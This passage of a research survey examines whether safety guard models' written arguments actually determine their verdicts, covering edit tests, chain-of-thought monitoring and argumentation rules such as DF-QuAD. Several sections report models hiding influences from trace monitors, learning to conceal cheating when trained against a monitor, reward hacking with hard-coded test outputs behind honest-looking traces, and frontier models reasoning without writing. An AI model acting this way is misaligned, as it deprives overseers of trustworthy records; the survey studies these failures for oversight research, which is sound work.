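GuardReasoner's steps are also free-form. Its training did not require it to say who could be harmed, state the rule, or answer critical questions. Na's result therefore doesn't show that an argument template would be useless, but it does mean that anyone who expects a template to improve accuracy needs to provide evidence.

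### Guards that read a written policy

A label-only guard like LeanGuard learns its policy only from labeled examples, so a developer who changes the policy has to relabel examples and train the guard again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight guards that instead take a written policy as input along with each message and reason about how it applies. If the developer of the medicine box assistant decided that a writer's unsupported claims no longer count as evidence, the developer could add that rule to the policy, and the guard could apply it to the next message.

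OpenAI recommends this approach for new kinds of harm, subtle cases, and risks with too few labelled examples to train a classifier. The company uses a similar internal guard, Safety Reasoner, to adjust its policies after it releases a model. In some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, smaller classifiers pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it.

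OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested guards on several policies at once, counting an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger guard was correct 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from. Since both models reason, the gain comes from the extra training. OpenAI warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than the guards, and that the guards' reasoning may not reflect the policy they were given.

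### Does reasoning help with new policies?

A guard can read a policy without writing any reasoning about it. To see what reasoning adds, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained one guard to work with reasoning on, with reasoning off, or in an automatic mode that reasons only about policies it judges difficult. They tested it on five standard safety tests and on policies from 20 categories that they had kept out of its training. They also tested other guards, including DynaGuard, which reads policies too:

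| Guard | Reasoning | F1, standard tests | F1, new policies | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard | Off | 89.8 | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| AdaGuard | On | 90.0 | 88.2 | 11.6 |
| AdaGuard | Automatic | 90.8 | 88.2 | 7.5 |
| DynaGuard-8B | Off | 84.0 | 79.6 | 2.3 |
| DynaGuard-8B | On | 84.8 | 79.4 | 6.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Low effort | 91.2 | 86.7 | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Medium effort | 90.6 | 86.6 | 22.1 |
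| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | High effort | 82.8 | 77.7 | 63.0 |

Reasoning raised AdaGuard's score by 1.6 points on new policies but only 0.2 on the standard tests, which fits Na's prediction that reasoning would help on harder tasks. The gain is small, though, and the other guards did not improve with more reasoning. AdaGuard's training may explain the difference, because it gives the largest reward when reasoning corrects a verdict the guard would otherwise get wrong and the largest penalty when reasoning makes a correct one wrong.

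Li and colleagues found a larger effect on DynaBench, a test in which a guard must find the relevant rules in a list of about 14 on average and up to 91. A guard that gave its verdict directly was right 68.1% of the time, and one that wrote out its reasoning first was right 73.1% of the time. A third version reasoned in ten internal steps without writing any text and scored 72.2%. Most of the benefit therefore came from extra computation before the verdict, which the guard did not need to write out.

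Li and colleagues also tested whether guards rely on the policy they are given. They took messages that broke one rule and removed only that rule, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general model, changed its verdict correctly 64% of the time without reasoning and 82% with it. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained to read policies, did so only 36% of the time. These results suggest that reasoning can tie a verdict more closely to the rules supplied.

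But reasoning doesn't guarantee this. GuardReasoner, which was trained on fixed categories of harm, was less accurate than Qwen3-4B without reasoning on two of Li and colleagues' tests with supplied rules, although it scored well above it on a third. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on changing rules and found that they often relied on what they had learned in training instead. In one of its examples, a model might flag a user's question about pain on a health forum that permits sexual topics. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning guards did better on custom policies, but warns that their written reasoning may contain errors.

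The guards that gained most from reasoning about policies followed fixed steps. AdaGuard describes the message, then each policy's scope, then whether the message complies. Li and colleagues' guard identifies what the user wants, selects the relevant rules, and gives a verdict that cites any rule the message broke. These steps resemble a short argument template without critical questions. Nobody seems to have compared them with free-form reasoning on the same policies, so the gain may come from reasoning in general.

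### Duties to explain a decision

A developer may need to give reasons even if the reasons don't improve the verdict. The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) requires hosting services, such as social networks, to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove or restrict their content. The statement must include the facts the decision relied on, the law or term of service the content broke, and any use of automated tools. This duty may not apply to an assistant that refuses the daughter's request, because it isn't removing her content.

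A label alone would not satisfy a duty to give reasons, but the guard does not have to write a long explanation for every message. Li and colleagues' guard outputs a verdict such as "unsafe, policy 4", which identifies the rule in a few tokens. Na suggests using a label-only guard and having a model write an explanation only when someone asks for one.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents a guard that works this way. It learned from another guard that writes the best case for a message being safe, the best case for it being unsafe, and a comparison of the two. The new guard represents these three parts internally and gives its verdict without writing them out, but can turn them into text on request. It was about as accurate as the guard it learned from and 19 times faster on single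 messages.

Such an explanation may give the user a clear and relevant reason that has little to do with why the guard blocked the message. Islam and colleagues trained their guard to reproduce the other guard's written reasoning, and the text it writes never affects the verdict.

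## Does the verdict depend on the stated argument?

A model can write a sensible argument before its verdict and still reach the verdict some other way, because it can still read the user's message when it gives the verdict. Testers can check for this by changing the argument and seeing whether the verdict changes with it, or by changing a detail of the message and seeing whether the argument mentions that detail. Models often fail both tests, though the results depend heavily on the model and the task.

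### The edit test

Somov and colleagues edited the intermediate records that twelve open-weight models wrote in four tasks. In each task, the model writes a record that people can inspect and edit, such as a checklist or query, and then gives a verdict. A fixed rule determines the one correct verdict for any such record.

| Task | What the model writes first | What the tester changes | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
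| Grading chemistry answers | A true-or-false checklist of points | Entries in the checklist | 1,233 |
| Checking factual claims | Yes-or-no answers to smaller questions | Some of the answers | 178 |
| Checking statements against a table | A query that looks up the relevant cells | A column or an operator | 1,252 |
| Predicting a program's output | The value of each variable, line by line | One value | 788 |

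In one grading case, a student had explained why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. Qwen-3 8B marked seven of the eight points on the checklist as true and gave a grade of 7. Without changing the student's answer, the researchers changed one "true" to "false" and put the edited checklist into the model's own reply, so that it only had to write the grade. It wrote 6, as the edited checklist implied.

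Two measures summarise many such cases. As before, *m* is the model's record, *y* its verdict and *C(m)* the verdict that the record implies, and an asterisk marks the versions after the edit. With *N* cases in total:

*F_ID = (number of cases where y = C(m)) / N*

*F_Strong = (number of cases where y = C(m) and y\* = C(m\*)) / N*

*gap = F_ID − F_Strong*

F_ID (for "in-distribution") measures consistency before anyone edits the record. F_Strong counts only the cases in which the verdict matches the record both before and after the edit, so it cannot be higher than F_ID.

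When Qwen-3 32B checked factual claims, its F_ID was 0.85 and its F_Strong was 0.50. Out of every 100 claims, the verdict matched the model's own checklist in 85, and in 50 of those it also matched the edited checklist. In the other 35, the model would normally have kept its old verdict even though the edit reversed the one the checklist implied, because the only verdicts are "supported" and "refuted". Someone who read the unedited records would find 85% of them consistent, but if they edited a consistent record, the new verdict would match the edit only about 59% of the time (0.50 divided by 0.85).

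### When the model can manage without the record

The same model did much better on grading and worse on programs. The last column gives the average gap across all twelve models:

| Task | F_ID, Qwen-3 32B | F_Strong, Qwen-3 32B | Gap, Qwen-3 32B | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Factual claims | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Tables | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
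| Programs | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

A model can have a small gap because it was rarely consistent to begin with. On the table task, most models' verdicts rarely matched their queries, and the smallest Llama model's never did, which gave it a gap of zero.

The gap tends to be larger when the model can reach a verdict directly from the input. Without a checklist, the models correctly judged an average of 82% of factual claims but only 27% of the chemistry answers. Larger models followed edited grading checklists more closely, probably because they were better at adding up the points. On programs, larger models followed the edits less closely. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, had a score of 0.74 before the edit and 0.16 after it, presumably because it could work out what the code does without the edited values.

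Part of the gap exists because models have trouble applying the rule. When a program does that final step instead, the gap nearly closes. But a safety judgment is probably more like checking a claim than adding up a grade. A capable model can judge the daughter's message about the medicine box without filling in any of the template's fields, so a designer can't rely on better models to close the gap.

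### Errors are easier to introduce than to correct

The researchers put a mistake into the model's record when it was right and replaced the record with a correct one when it was wrong. Most models followed the planted mistakes more often than the corrections. The difference was clearest in grading and table checking, and smallest for factual claims.

Oversight needs the opposite pattern, because a reviewer edits a record to fix it. Somov and colleagues did not isolate the cause. One possible reason is that corrections, unlike planted mistakes, all go to cases the model has already got wrong, and a model that found a case hard may also struggle to work out what the corrected record implies. The model's misreading of the input also remains after the correction and could pull the verdict back. This explanation is less likely, because a correct reading should pull just as hard against a planted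 mistake.

### Can instructions or training close the gap?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that the record has priority. Somov and colleagues' strongest prompt told it to treat the record as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", even against common sense. They also tried preference training, which shows a model pairs of responses and trains it to favour one of each pair. Here the favoured response followed the edited record and the other kept the original verdict. The table gives F_Strong for the two models they tried this on:

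| Task | Qwen-3 8B: ordinary prompt | Qwen-3 8B: strongest prompt | Qwen-3 8B: preference training | Llama-3.1 8B: ordinary prompt | Llama-3.1 8B: strongest prompt | Llama-3.1 8B: preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Factual claims | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Tables | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
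| Programs | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The stronger prompt helped in three of eight cases and hurt in three. Preference training raised seven of the eight scores, but several of the gains were tiny.

After preference training, Qwen-3 8B judged 92% of factual claims correctly, up from 63%, and its F_ID rose from 0.72 to 0.93. F_Strong was the only score that fell, from 0.31 to 0.29, so the gap between F_ID and F_Strong grew from 41 points to 64. A developer who measured only accuracy and consistency would have called the training a success.

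### How far the result carries over

These experiments only loosely resemble a current assistant filling in a safety template. All twelve models are open-weight, because the test requires putting edited text into the model's reply, which most closed models don't allow. The researchers also switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning for a fair comparison with the others. A model that reasons before its verdict might give more weight to an edited checklist, or it might notice the edit and reject it.

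The model can also have good reason to reject an edit. It still sees the student's answer, and the ordinary prompt doesn't mention that anyone may change the checklist. A careful human grader who found a false entry might well ignore it and go back to the answer. A failed edit test shows that a reviewer can't control the verdict by editing the checklist. It is weaker evidence that the model ignored the checklist when it first reached the verdict.

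Unlike a checklist, an argument about harm also has no fixed scoring rule, so a tester has to look for premises whose effect on the verdict is clear.

### Editing one premise in the medicine box case

The record for helping the daughter contains such a premise, "the writer may open the box". The developer's rule lets the assistant help only someone who may open the box, so if a tester changes the premise to "the writer may not open the box", the record implies refusal whatever the other fields contain. The test would run as follows:

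1. Have the model fill in the template for the daughter's message 20 times, and count how often it helps.
2. In each record that supports helping, change the premise. Also change the likelihood field, which gives the risk as low "given that the writer may open the box", because the record would otherwise contradict itself.
3. Remove the verdict and have the model write a new one.
4. As a control, take the original records and make a change that should not matter, such as rewording the entry on what the answer adds.

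Suppose the model helps in all 20 runs before the edit, in 12 after it, and in all 20 after the control edit. The premise has some influence on the verdict, since the harmless control edit changed nothing. But in 12 runs the model would still explain how to open the box to someone who, according to the record, may not open it. The model also has no good reason to overrule the new premise, which doesn't contradict the daughter's message because she never wrote that she may open the box.

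The opposite edit is harder to interpret. If the tester adds evidence to the record for refusing that the writer is allowed to open the box, the rule no longer forbids helping, but it doesn't require it either. A model that still refused because an overdose could be serious would not clearly have failed. This is a problem for anyone who wants to correct needless refusals, because developers' rules more often state when a model must refuse than when it must help.

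### Does each step matter?

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from a model's written reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. They measured necessity, the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer, and sufficiency, the share that led to the same answer when the model saw only that sentence and the question.

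Results varied widely across 16 models. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive, removing a sentence changed its answer 0.1% of the time. For o4-mini, an older OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason, the rate was 88%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was 15% on reviews and 5% on school mathematics, and for a version of DeepSeek-R1, it was 40% and 91%.

Asking for better reasons in a template may not make the verdict depend more on them. When Basu and Chakraborty asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it, the model wrote more steps (17.6 on average instead of 12.3) and described their importance, but its answer depended on them hardly any more than before. Necessity rose from 14.1% to 15.4%, which is well within the noise for 100 reviews.

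A second prompt asked the model to go through the signs of the reviewer's opinion one by one. The model then relied on its steps somewhat more, with necessity rising from 11.9% to 20.6%, but its accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

Low necessity does not prove that the stated reasoning has no effect on the answer, because steps can overlap. If a record gives two good reasons for refusing, a model that depends on both should still refuse when one is removed. Basu and Chakraborty reply that GPT-5.4's score of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer, which they consider absurd. But two routes are enough, because if either of two steps can settle the answer alone, removing just one never changes it and necessity is zero. The very high scores are also open to doubt, since a missing sentence may confuse a model for reasons unrelated to the sentence's content.

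The measure is more useful for comparing cases. Necessity for Claude Opus was 3% on invented reviews that contained a single clue and 35% on reviews that pointed both ways, such as one that praised the story and condemned the acting. Two other models with low necessity on ordinary reviews showed the same pattern. Hard safety judgments also have considerations on both sides, so their stated reasons may matter more than those in obvious cases. However, no one has run the removal test on safety judgments, and doing so would require removing overlapping reasons together.

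### Answering the parts separately

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tried to make a model's reasoning more faithful by having it break each question into smaller ones. In one version, the model wrote and answered the smaller questions in a single text. In the other, called factored decomposition, it answered each one in a separate conversation that did not contain the original question, then combined the answers.

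The model was an early relative of Claude 1.3, and the test used 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The researchers measured how often inserted mistakes in the reasoning changed the final answer. They also measured how much accuracy fell when they biased the prompt towards wrong answers, for example by having the user suggest one:

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by inserted mistakes | Change in accuracy with a biased prompt |
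|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
| Smaller questions in a single text | 85.6% | 28.7% | −16.0 points |
| Smaller questions in separate conversations | 81.8% | 33.6% | −3.6 points |

Writing the reasoning as questions and answers tripled the effect of inserted mistakes, with almost no loss of accuracy. But it left the model slightly more susceptible to the biased prompt than ordinary reasoning did. The bias fell only when the model answered each small question in a separate conversation, because those conversations left out the user's suggestion.

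An argument template is like the middle row because it divides the reasoning into fields, but the model fills them all in with the whole message in view. To get the benefit of the last row, a designer could have a separate call to the model answer "Does a locksmith need proof of ownership to open a small lock?" without showing it the daughter's message. This suits general questions, but whether the writer may open the box depends on the message, so a separate call for that question would need at least part of it. These results are three years old, and current reasoning models may respond differently.

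### Do refusals depend on the trace?

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) provide the most direct evidence for safety judgments in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*. They had four open-weight reasoning models each write five reasoning traces for each of 1,946 harmful and borderline requests. The same model then wrote five answers from each trace, and they scored how far each answer complied. If a model's decision to refuse were fixed before it began to reason, its refusal rate for a given request should be the same across traces.

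Holding the reasoning trace fixed made the outcomes much more uniform in all four models. For some requests, one trace led to refusal every time and another to compliance every time. In GPT-OSS-20B, the model its developer had explicitly trained to reason about safety policies, the trace almost completely determined the outcome.

This seems to conflict with Na's finding that a guard model rarely changed its verdict when it wrote new reasoning. But the two tests used different models and requests, and Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately included requests near the boundary between harmful and harmless, where verdicts change more easily.

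A verdict can depend on the trace and still not depend on the argument in it. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the first sentence of the trace often determined whether the model complied. Asked about identity theft, the model nearly always complied if its trace began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" and always refused if it began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". Neither sentence contains a reason for or against helping. The wording seems to cast the model as either a person solving a problem or an assistant who has received a request, and the verdict follows from that role. The same openings had broadly similar effects on a second model trained on R1's outputs. In GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, the outcome developed gradually over the whole trace.

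*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) uses a probe to estimate, from a model's internal state, how strongly the model is heading towards refusal. In reasoning models that did badly on safety tests, this estimate dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer, while models with better safety records showed little or no drop. A model can therefore head towards refusal during its reasoning trace and then comply, without any change in its stated reasons.

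### Influences that the argument leaves out

Even if every premise in a record affects the verdict, something outside the record may affect it too. Suppose a model more readily accepts claims written in fluent English. It enters "the writer may open the box" as an assumption when the message is well written, but requires evidence when the message is clumsy. Both records are complete, both verdicts follow from their premises, and both would pass the edit test. The writer's English influenced the verdict earlier, when the model decided what to enter, and the template has no field for recording that influence.

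A tester has to change the message to find such influences. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) did this with seven reasoning models. In one experiment, a model helped with an everyday choice, such as which flight to book. The researchers then added a passing remark against the option it had chosen, for example that people had criticised the airline's labour practices. The remark changed the choice in 31% to 53% of cases, depending on the model.

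A second model, given the remark to look for, monitored the trace and found signs of the remark's influence in only 16% of the changed choices. When the researchers told the first model to act on the remark and hide that it had done so, the monitor caught 62%, because the instruction often appeared in the trace.

The researchers added a prompt telling the model to base its analysis on practical factors such as price and timing, not on background details. The remarks changed nearly as many choices as before, but the monitor's detection rate fell to 5%. Medical ratings followed the same pattern. Irrelevant details such as a patient's mention of astrology shifted the models' ratings, and a prompt to focus on substance cut detection from 42% to 5%. A template also instructs the model to write about certain factors, so other factors may well be left out of the record while still affecting the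 decision.

The problem is smaller in some settings. The monitor detected 93% of the influences when models chose a software library. On the choices where the researchers could test this, detection also rose from 12% to 51% when the model had to reason through several linked facts to see what a remark implied. The study had only summaries of the Claude models' traces, so the monitor may have missed things in the full traces.

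It also matters whether the argument appears in the reasoning trace or the final answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to wrong answers, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When the hint changed the answer, a keyword search found some acknowledgement of it in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its traces and none of its final answers.

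Young interprets this as suppression, but a short answer may simply leave out most of what is in the trace. Either way, a justification written for the user is a poorer guide to these influences than the trace, though the trace does not always reveal them. On a stricter measure, where a judging model decided whether the model had acknowledged the hint's role in its trace, the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was lowest for hints about what the model had supposedly answered before.

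Testing the verdict directly is safer than adding a template field such as "What else in the message affected this verdict?", because a model can leave that field blank as easily as it leaves an influence out of its trace. For the medicine box, a tester could send the daughter's message many times in fluent English and many times in clumsy English. If the model helps more often with the fluent version and no record mentions how well the message was written, the records are incomplete.

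### Rewarding good-looking arguments

A developer might try to improve the recorded arguments by rewarding a model both for the right verdict and for an argument that a judging model rates highly. If fluent English happens to predict the right verdict in the training data, the model earns reward by relying on it, but admitting this in the argument would lower the judge's rating. The model would then score highest by using fluency to reach its verdict and giving other reasons in its argument.

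Duzan and Cooper Stickland cite a similar result from Baker and colleagues (2025). Reading a model's trace caught cheating better than watching its actions alone, but when the researchers trained the model against the monitor that read the trace, it learned to hide its cheating. Rewarding only the answer also carries risks. Basu and Chakraborty cite a study by Han and colleagues (2026) in which such training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. Yet Basu and Chakraborty credit reinforcement learning with the high step necessity of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Both findings can be true if the effect depends on whether the training tasks offer a shortcut.

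In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) built tasks with an obvious shortcut. In one, a small model learned arithmetic from questions that each included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed the guess even when it was wrong, and rarely mentioned it. In another, models had to fix faulty code but earned the reward by passing tests they could see. They learned to write a table of the expected outputs instead of fixing the code, while their traces described an honest search for the bug.

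Jia and colleagues want whatever matters in the prompt to reach the answer through the trace. In their notation, *P* is the prompt, *C* the trace and *A* the answer, and one of their three conditions is

*I(P; A | C) ≈ 0*

This means that anyone who has read the trace would learn almost nothing more about the answer by also reading the prompt. An unstated influence on the answer violates this condition. The edit test checks a different condition, that changing the trace changes the answer. The remaining condition is that the trace contains enough information to predict the answer.

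Their methods leave the reward unchanged and alter how the model learns from it. One prevents the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while each update is calculated, so the model can improve its answers only through the trace. Another lets only positions in the trace directly adjust the model's parameters.

With these changes, models mentioned the professor's guess far more often. With three of the four methods, they also revealed the tables of outputs in their traces, but they kept writing the tables. In a third experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics without any hints. In testing, it followed wrong hints about as often as an ordinarily trained model, but its traces showed the hints' influence much more reliably.

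This is still an improvement for an auditor, who can object to a bad reason only if it appears in the record. However, the largest model had only 12 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved safety judgments. Nobody seems to have trained a model this way to fill in an argument template.

### Traces of frontier models in late 2026

The most capable models may depend less on their reasoning traces. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers commonly use one model to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

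One of these properties is the need to write in order to think. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. A person can decide whether to help the daughter in less time than that. A model with this ability could decide before it fills in the first field, so a designer can't assume that it needed the record to reach its verdict.

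AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though the tests don't show how often models do this without instructions. The models still had trouble leaving content out over tens of thousands of words, so a long trace from an agent working on a hard task is likely to reveal more than a one-page argument about a single message. For short judgments, a developer would have to run edits like those in the medicine box test on the model in use, and repeat them whenever the model changes.

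## Can the verdict be computed from the argument?

A designer who doesn't trust a model to follow its own record can have the model write the checklist or arguments and use a fixed rule to derive the verdict from them. If a reviewer corrects the record, applying the rule to the corrected version gives the new verdict. The rule must suit defeasible arguments, and the verdict is only as good as the checklist or arguments the model writes.

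### Handing the last step to a program

Somov and colleagues tried computing the verdict with eight of their models, on the same four tasks as the edit test. The model had to call a program and pass it the contents of the record, such as the true and false entries of a grading checklist, instead of writing a grade or verdict itself. The program applied the task's rule, and its output counted as the model's decision. They then edited the record and checked whether the model passed the edited version to the program.

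For most combinations of model and task, the gap between consistency before and after the edit fell below 0.03. The largest improvement came on factual claims, where gaps of up to 0.63 shrank to 0.03 or less for every model. The size of that improvement is uncertain, because the paper reports a gap of 0.63 for Qwen-3 8B without the program in this comparison but 0.41 in its main results. Some small models had trouble writing the call. On grading, gaps remained at 0.26 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon-3 3B.

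Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap arose because models had difficulty applying the rule, not because they bypassed the record. But the program removes both obstacles at once, since the model no longer has to apply the rule itself and can no longer answer straight from the input. On the task of predicting a program's output, they themselves credit the improvement to blocking that shortcut. Either way, a reviewer who corrects a checklist now nearly always gets the corrected verdict.

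However, the model still fills in the checklist, and if it makes a wrong entry, the program will compute a wrong grade. The model also copies the record into the call, although a designer could avoid that by having software read the fields directly. For the medicine box, a designer must also supply the rule.

### Which arguments survive?

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, offers a very simple kind of rule. It ignores what the arguments say and looks only at which argument attacks which. Three arguments from the medicine box case show how it works:

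- **A:** The assistant should explain how to open the box, because the father needs tonight's dose.
- **B:** It should not, because the writer may be someone the lock should keep out.
- **C:** Nothing in the message suggests that the lock is there to keep the writer out.

Argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. The procedure first accepts every argument that nothing attacks, which here means C. It then rejects any argument that an accepted one attacks, so it rejects B. B was A's only attacker, so the procedure now accepts A. Without C, the procedure would accept B and reject A.

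Suppose a reviewer objects that a liar would leave out any warning sign, so the absence of one proves nothing. This objection means B now attacks C as well. Every argument then has an attacker, so the procedure cannot accept any of them and leaves all three undecided. Someone could consistently accept A and C together, or B alone, but there is nothing in the graph that favours either position. The designer still needs a default for undecided cases, which Carneades provides by assigning a burden of proof to each premise.

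Dung's graphs also treat all attacks alike. A far-fetched worry defeats an excellent reason for helping unless another argument defeats the worry. Safety judgments usually involve reasons of different strength on both sides, so a designer may want a rule that weighs them.

### Giving arguments a strength

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, add numbers to the graph. Their method decides whether a factual claim is true, in four steps:

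1. **Generate.** A language model writes one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it, or "N/A" if it has no convincing argument to offer. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of these two.
2. **Score.** In a separate prompt, the model states how confident it is that each argument is valid and makes a compelling case. This number, from 0 to 1, is the argument's base score. The claim itself starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own confidence in it.
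3. **Combine.** A formula called DF-QuAD adjusts the claim's score in the light of the arguments.
4. **Apply a threshold.** The claim counts as true if its final strength is above 0.5.

DF-QuAD first combines all the attacks into one number, and all the supports into another. For arguments with strengths *v₁* to *vₙ*, the combined strength is

*F = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)*

and it is zero if there are no arguments. Let *b* be the claim's base score, *a* the combined attack and *s* the combined support. The claim's final strength is then

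*b − b(a − s)* if *a* is at least as large as *s*

*b + (1 − b)(s − a)* if *s* is larger

To use the method for a safety judgment, a designer can treat "the assistant should explain how to open the box" as the claim and start it at 0.5. Suppose the model writes two attacks. The first is that the writer may be someone the lock should keep out (0.6), and the second is that an overdose could do permanent damage (0.5). It also writes one support, that the father may miss tonight's dose (0.4).

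The combined attack is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. It exceeds the support by 0.4, so the final strength is 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.3, and the assistant refuses. A reviewer then notices that nothing in the message backs the first attack and lowers it to 0.1. That isn't enough to change the verdict. The reviewer also thinks the model underrated the missed dose, and raises the support to 0.7:

| Version of the record | First attack | Second attack | Support | Combined attack | Final strength | Verdict |
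|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the model scored it | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Refuse |
| First attack lowered | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.425 | Refuse |
| Support raised as well | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.575 | Help |

The starting score works as a presumption. If the claim starts at 0.5, the assistant helps only if the combined support is greater than the combined attack. If the designer had started it at 0.7, the reviewer's first correction would have been enough for the assistant to help, because the final score would have been 0.7 − (0.7 × 0.15) = 0.595.

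The formula counts every argument as a separate consideration, even when one repeats another. If the model writes the overdose worry twice in different words, at 0.5 each time, the two versions combine to 0.75. Freedman and colleagues' prompt also has the model score how valid and compelling an argument is, without specifying whether an unlikely but fatal overdose should score high or low. A designer would have to tell the model how to weigh severity against likelihood, or the same score could mean different things coming from different models.

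### What an edit can change

Freedman and colleagues prove that, under DF-QuAD, adding an argument that favours a claim or raising its score never lowers the claim's strength, and adding an argument that counts against the claim or raising its score never increases the claim's strength. In one of their examples, the method wrongly labelled a claim false. A user saw that the attacking argument was fallacious and lowered its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed the label to true.

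An edit can still have no effect. If the model gives one attack a score of 1, the combined attack is 1 whatever the other attacks score, so deleting the others would not change it. Freedman and colleagues note that a different formula, the quadratic energy model, satisfies stricter versions of these guarantees. Even with DF-QuAD, a reviewer should see the final strength as well as the verdict. The first correction in the table raised the strength from 0.3 to 0.425, but someone who saw only "refuse" both times might conclude that the correction had no effect.

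Adding an argument is often more natural than adjusting a number. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends a medicine because it treats the patient's condition. When the physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, the system recalculates and may reverse its recommendation. In the medicine box case, no field of the template covered whether the father wants his daughter to open the box, but a reviewer could add that consideration.

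### Is it as accurate as asking the model?

Freedman and colleagues compared their method with asking the model directly and with asking it to reason step by step first. They used three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. One set contained common misconceptions, one required several steps of reasoning, and one came from medical exams. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for some of the models, with one supporting and one attacking argument per claim:

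| Model and claims | Direct answer | Step by step | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | Arguments, claim starts at model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 78 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| GPT-4o mini, several steps | 77 | 75 | 66 | 74 |
| GPT-4o mini, medical | 74 | 72 | 62 | 71 |
| Mixtral, misconceptions | 77 | 76 | 72 | 81 |
| Mixtral, several steps | 68 | 64 | 62 | 68 |
| Mixtral, medical | 60 | 61 | 59 | 61 |
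| GPT-3.5-turbo, medical | 67 | 67 | 56 | 57 |
| GPT-4o, medical | 85 | 85 | 74 | 83 |

Freedman and colleagues call the method's performance comparable to step-by-step reasoning. Across all 22 combinations of model and claims, the version in the last column did better than step-by-step reasoning in four, equally well in one and worse in 17. Most of the losses were three points or less, which could be chance with 500 claims, but GPT-3.5-turbo lost ten points on medical claims. The method therefore seems slightly less accurate, but it gives a verdict that a reviewer can recalculate. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the comparison would need to be repeated with current ones.

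### Corrections that carry over

An edit to one record doesn't affect the next message, so a reviewer might have to make the same correction every day. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system that avoids this by sharing arguments between cases and also handles more than two options. A language model reads policy documents, lists the available options, and writes a general set of scored arguments for each option, with a condition for when each argument applies. For a new case, the model only extracts the relevant facts. Software then drops the arguments whose conditions the case doesn't meet and scores every option with DF-QuAD.

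The researchers tested ArgEval on nine treatments for glioblastoma, a brain tumour, using four clinical guidelines and 360 invented patients. Each treatment was labelled as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended for each patient, using rules reviewed by an oncologist. The best version of ArgEval matched 88% of these labels, about the same as a model asked directly about each patient, but the worst matched 44%. The results probably varied this much because an error in the general arguments affects every patient they apply to.

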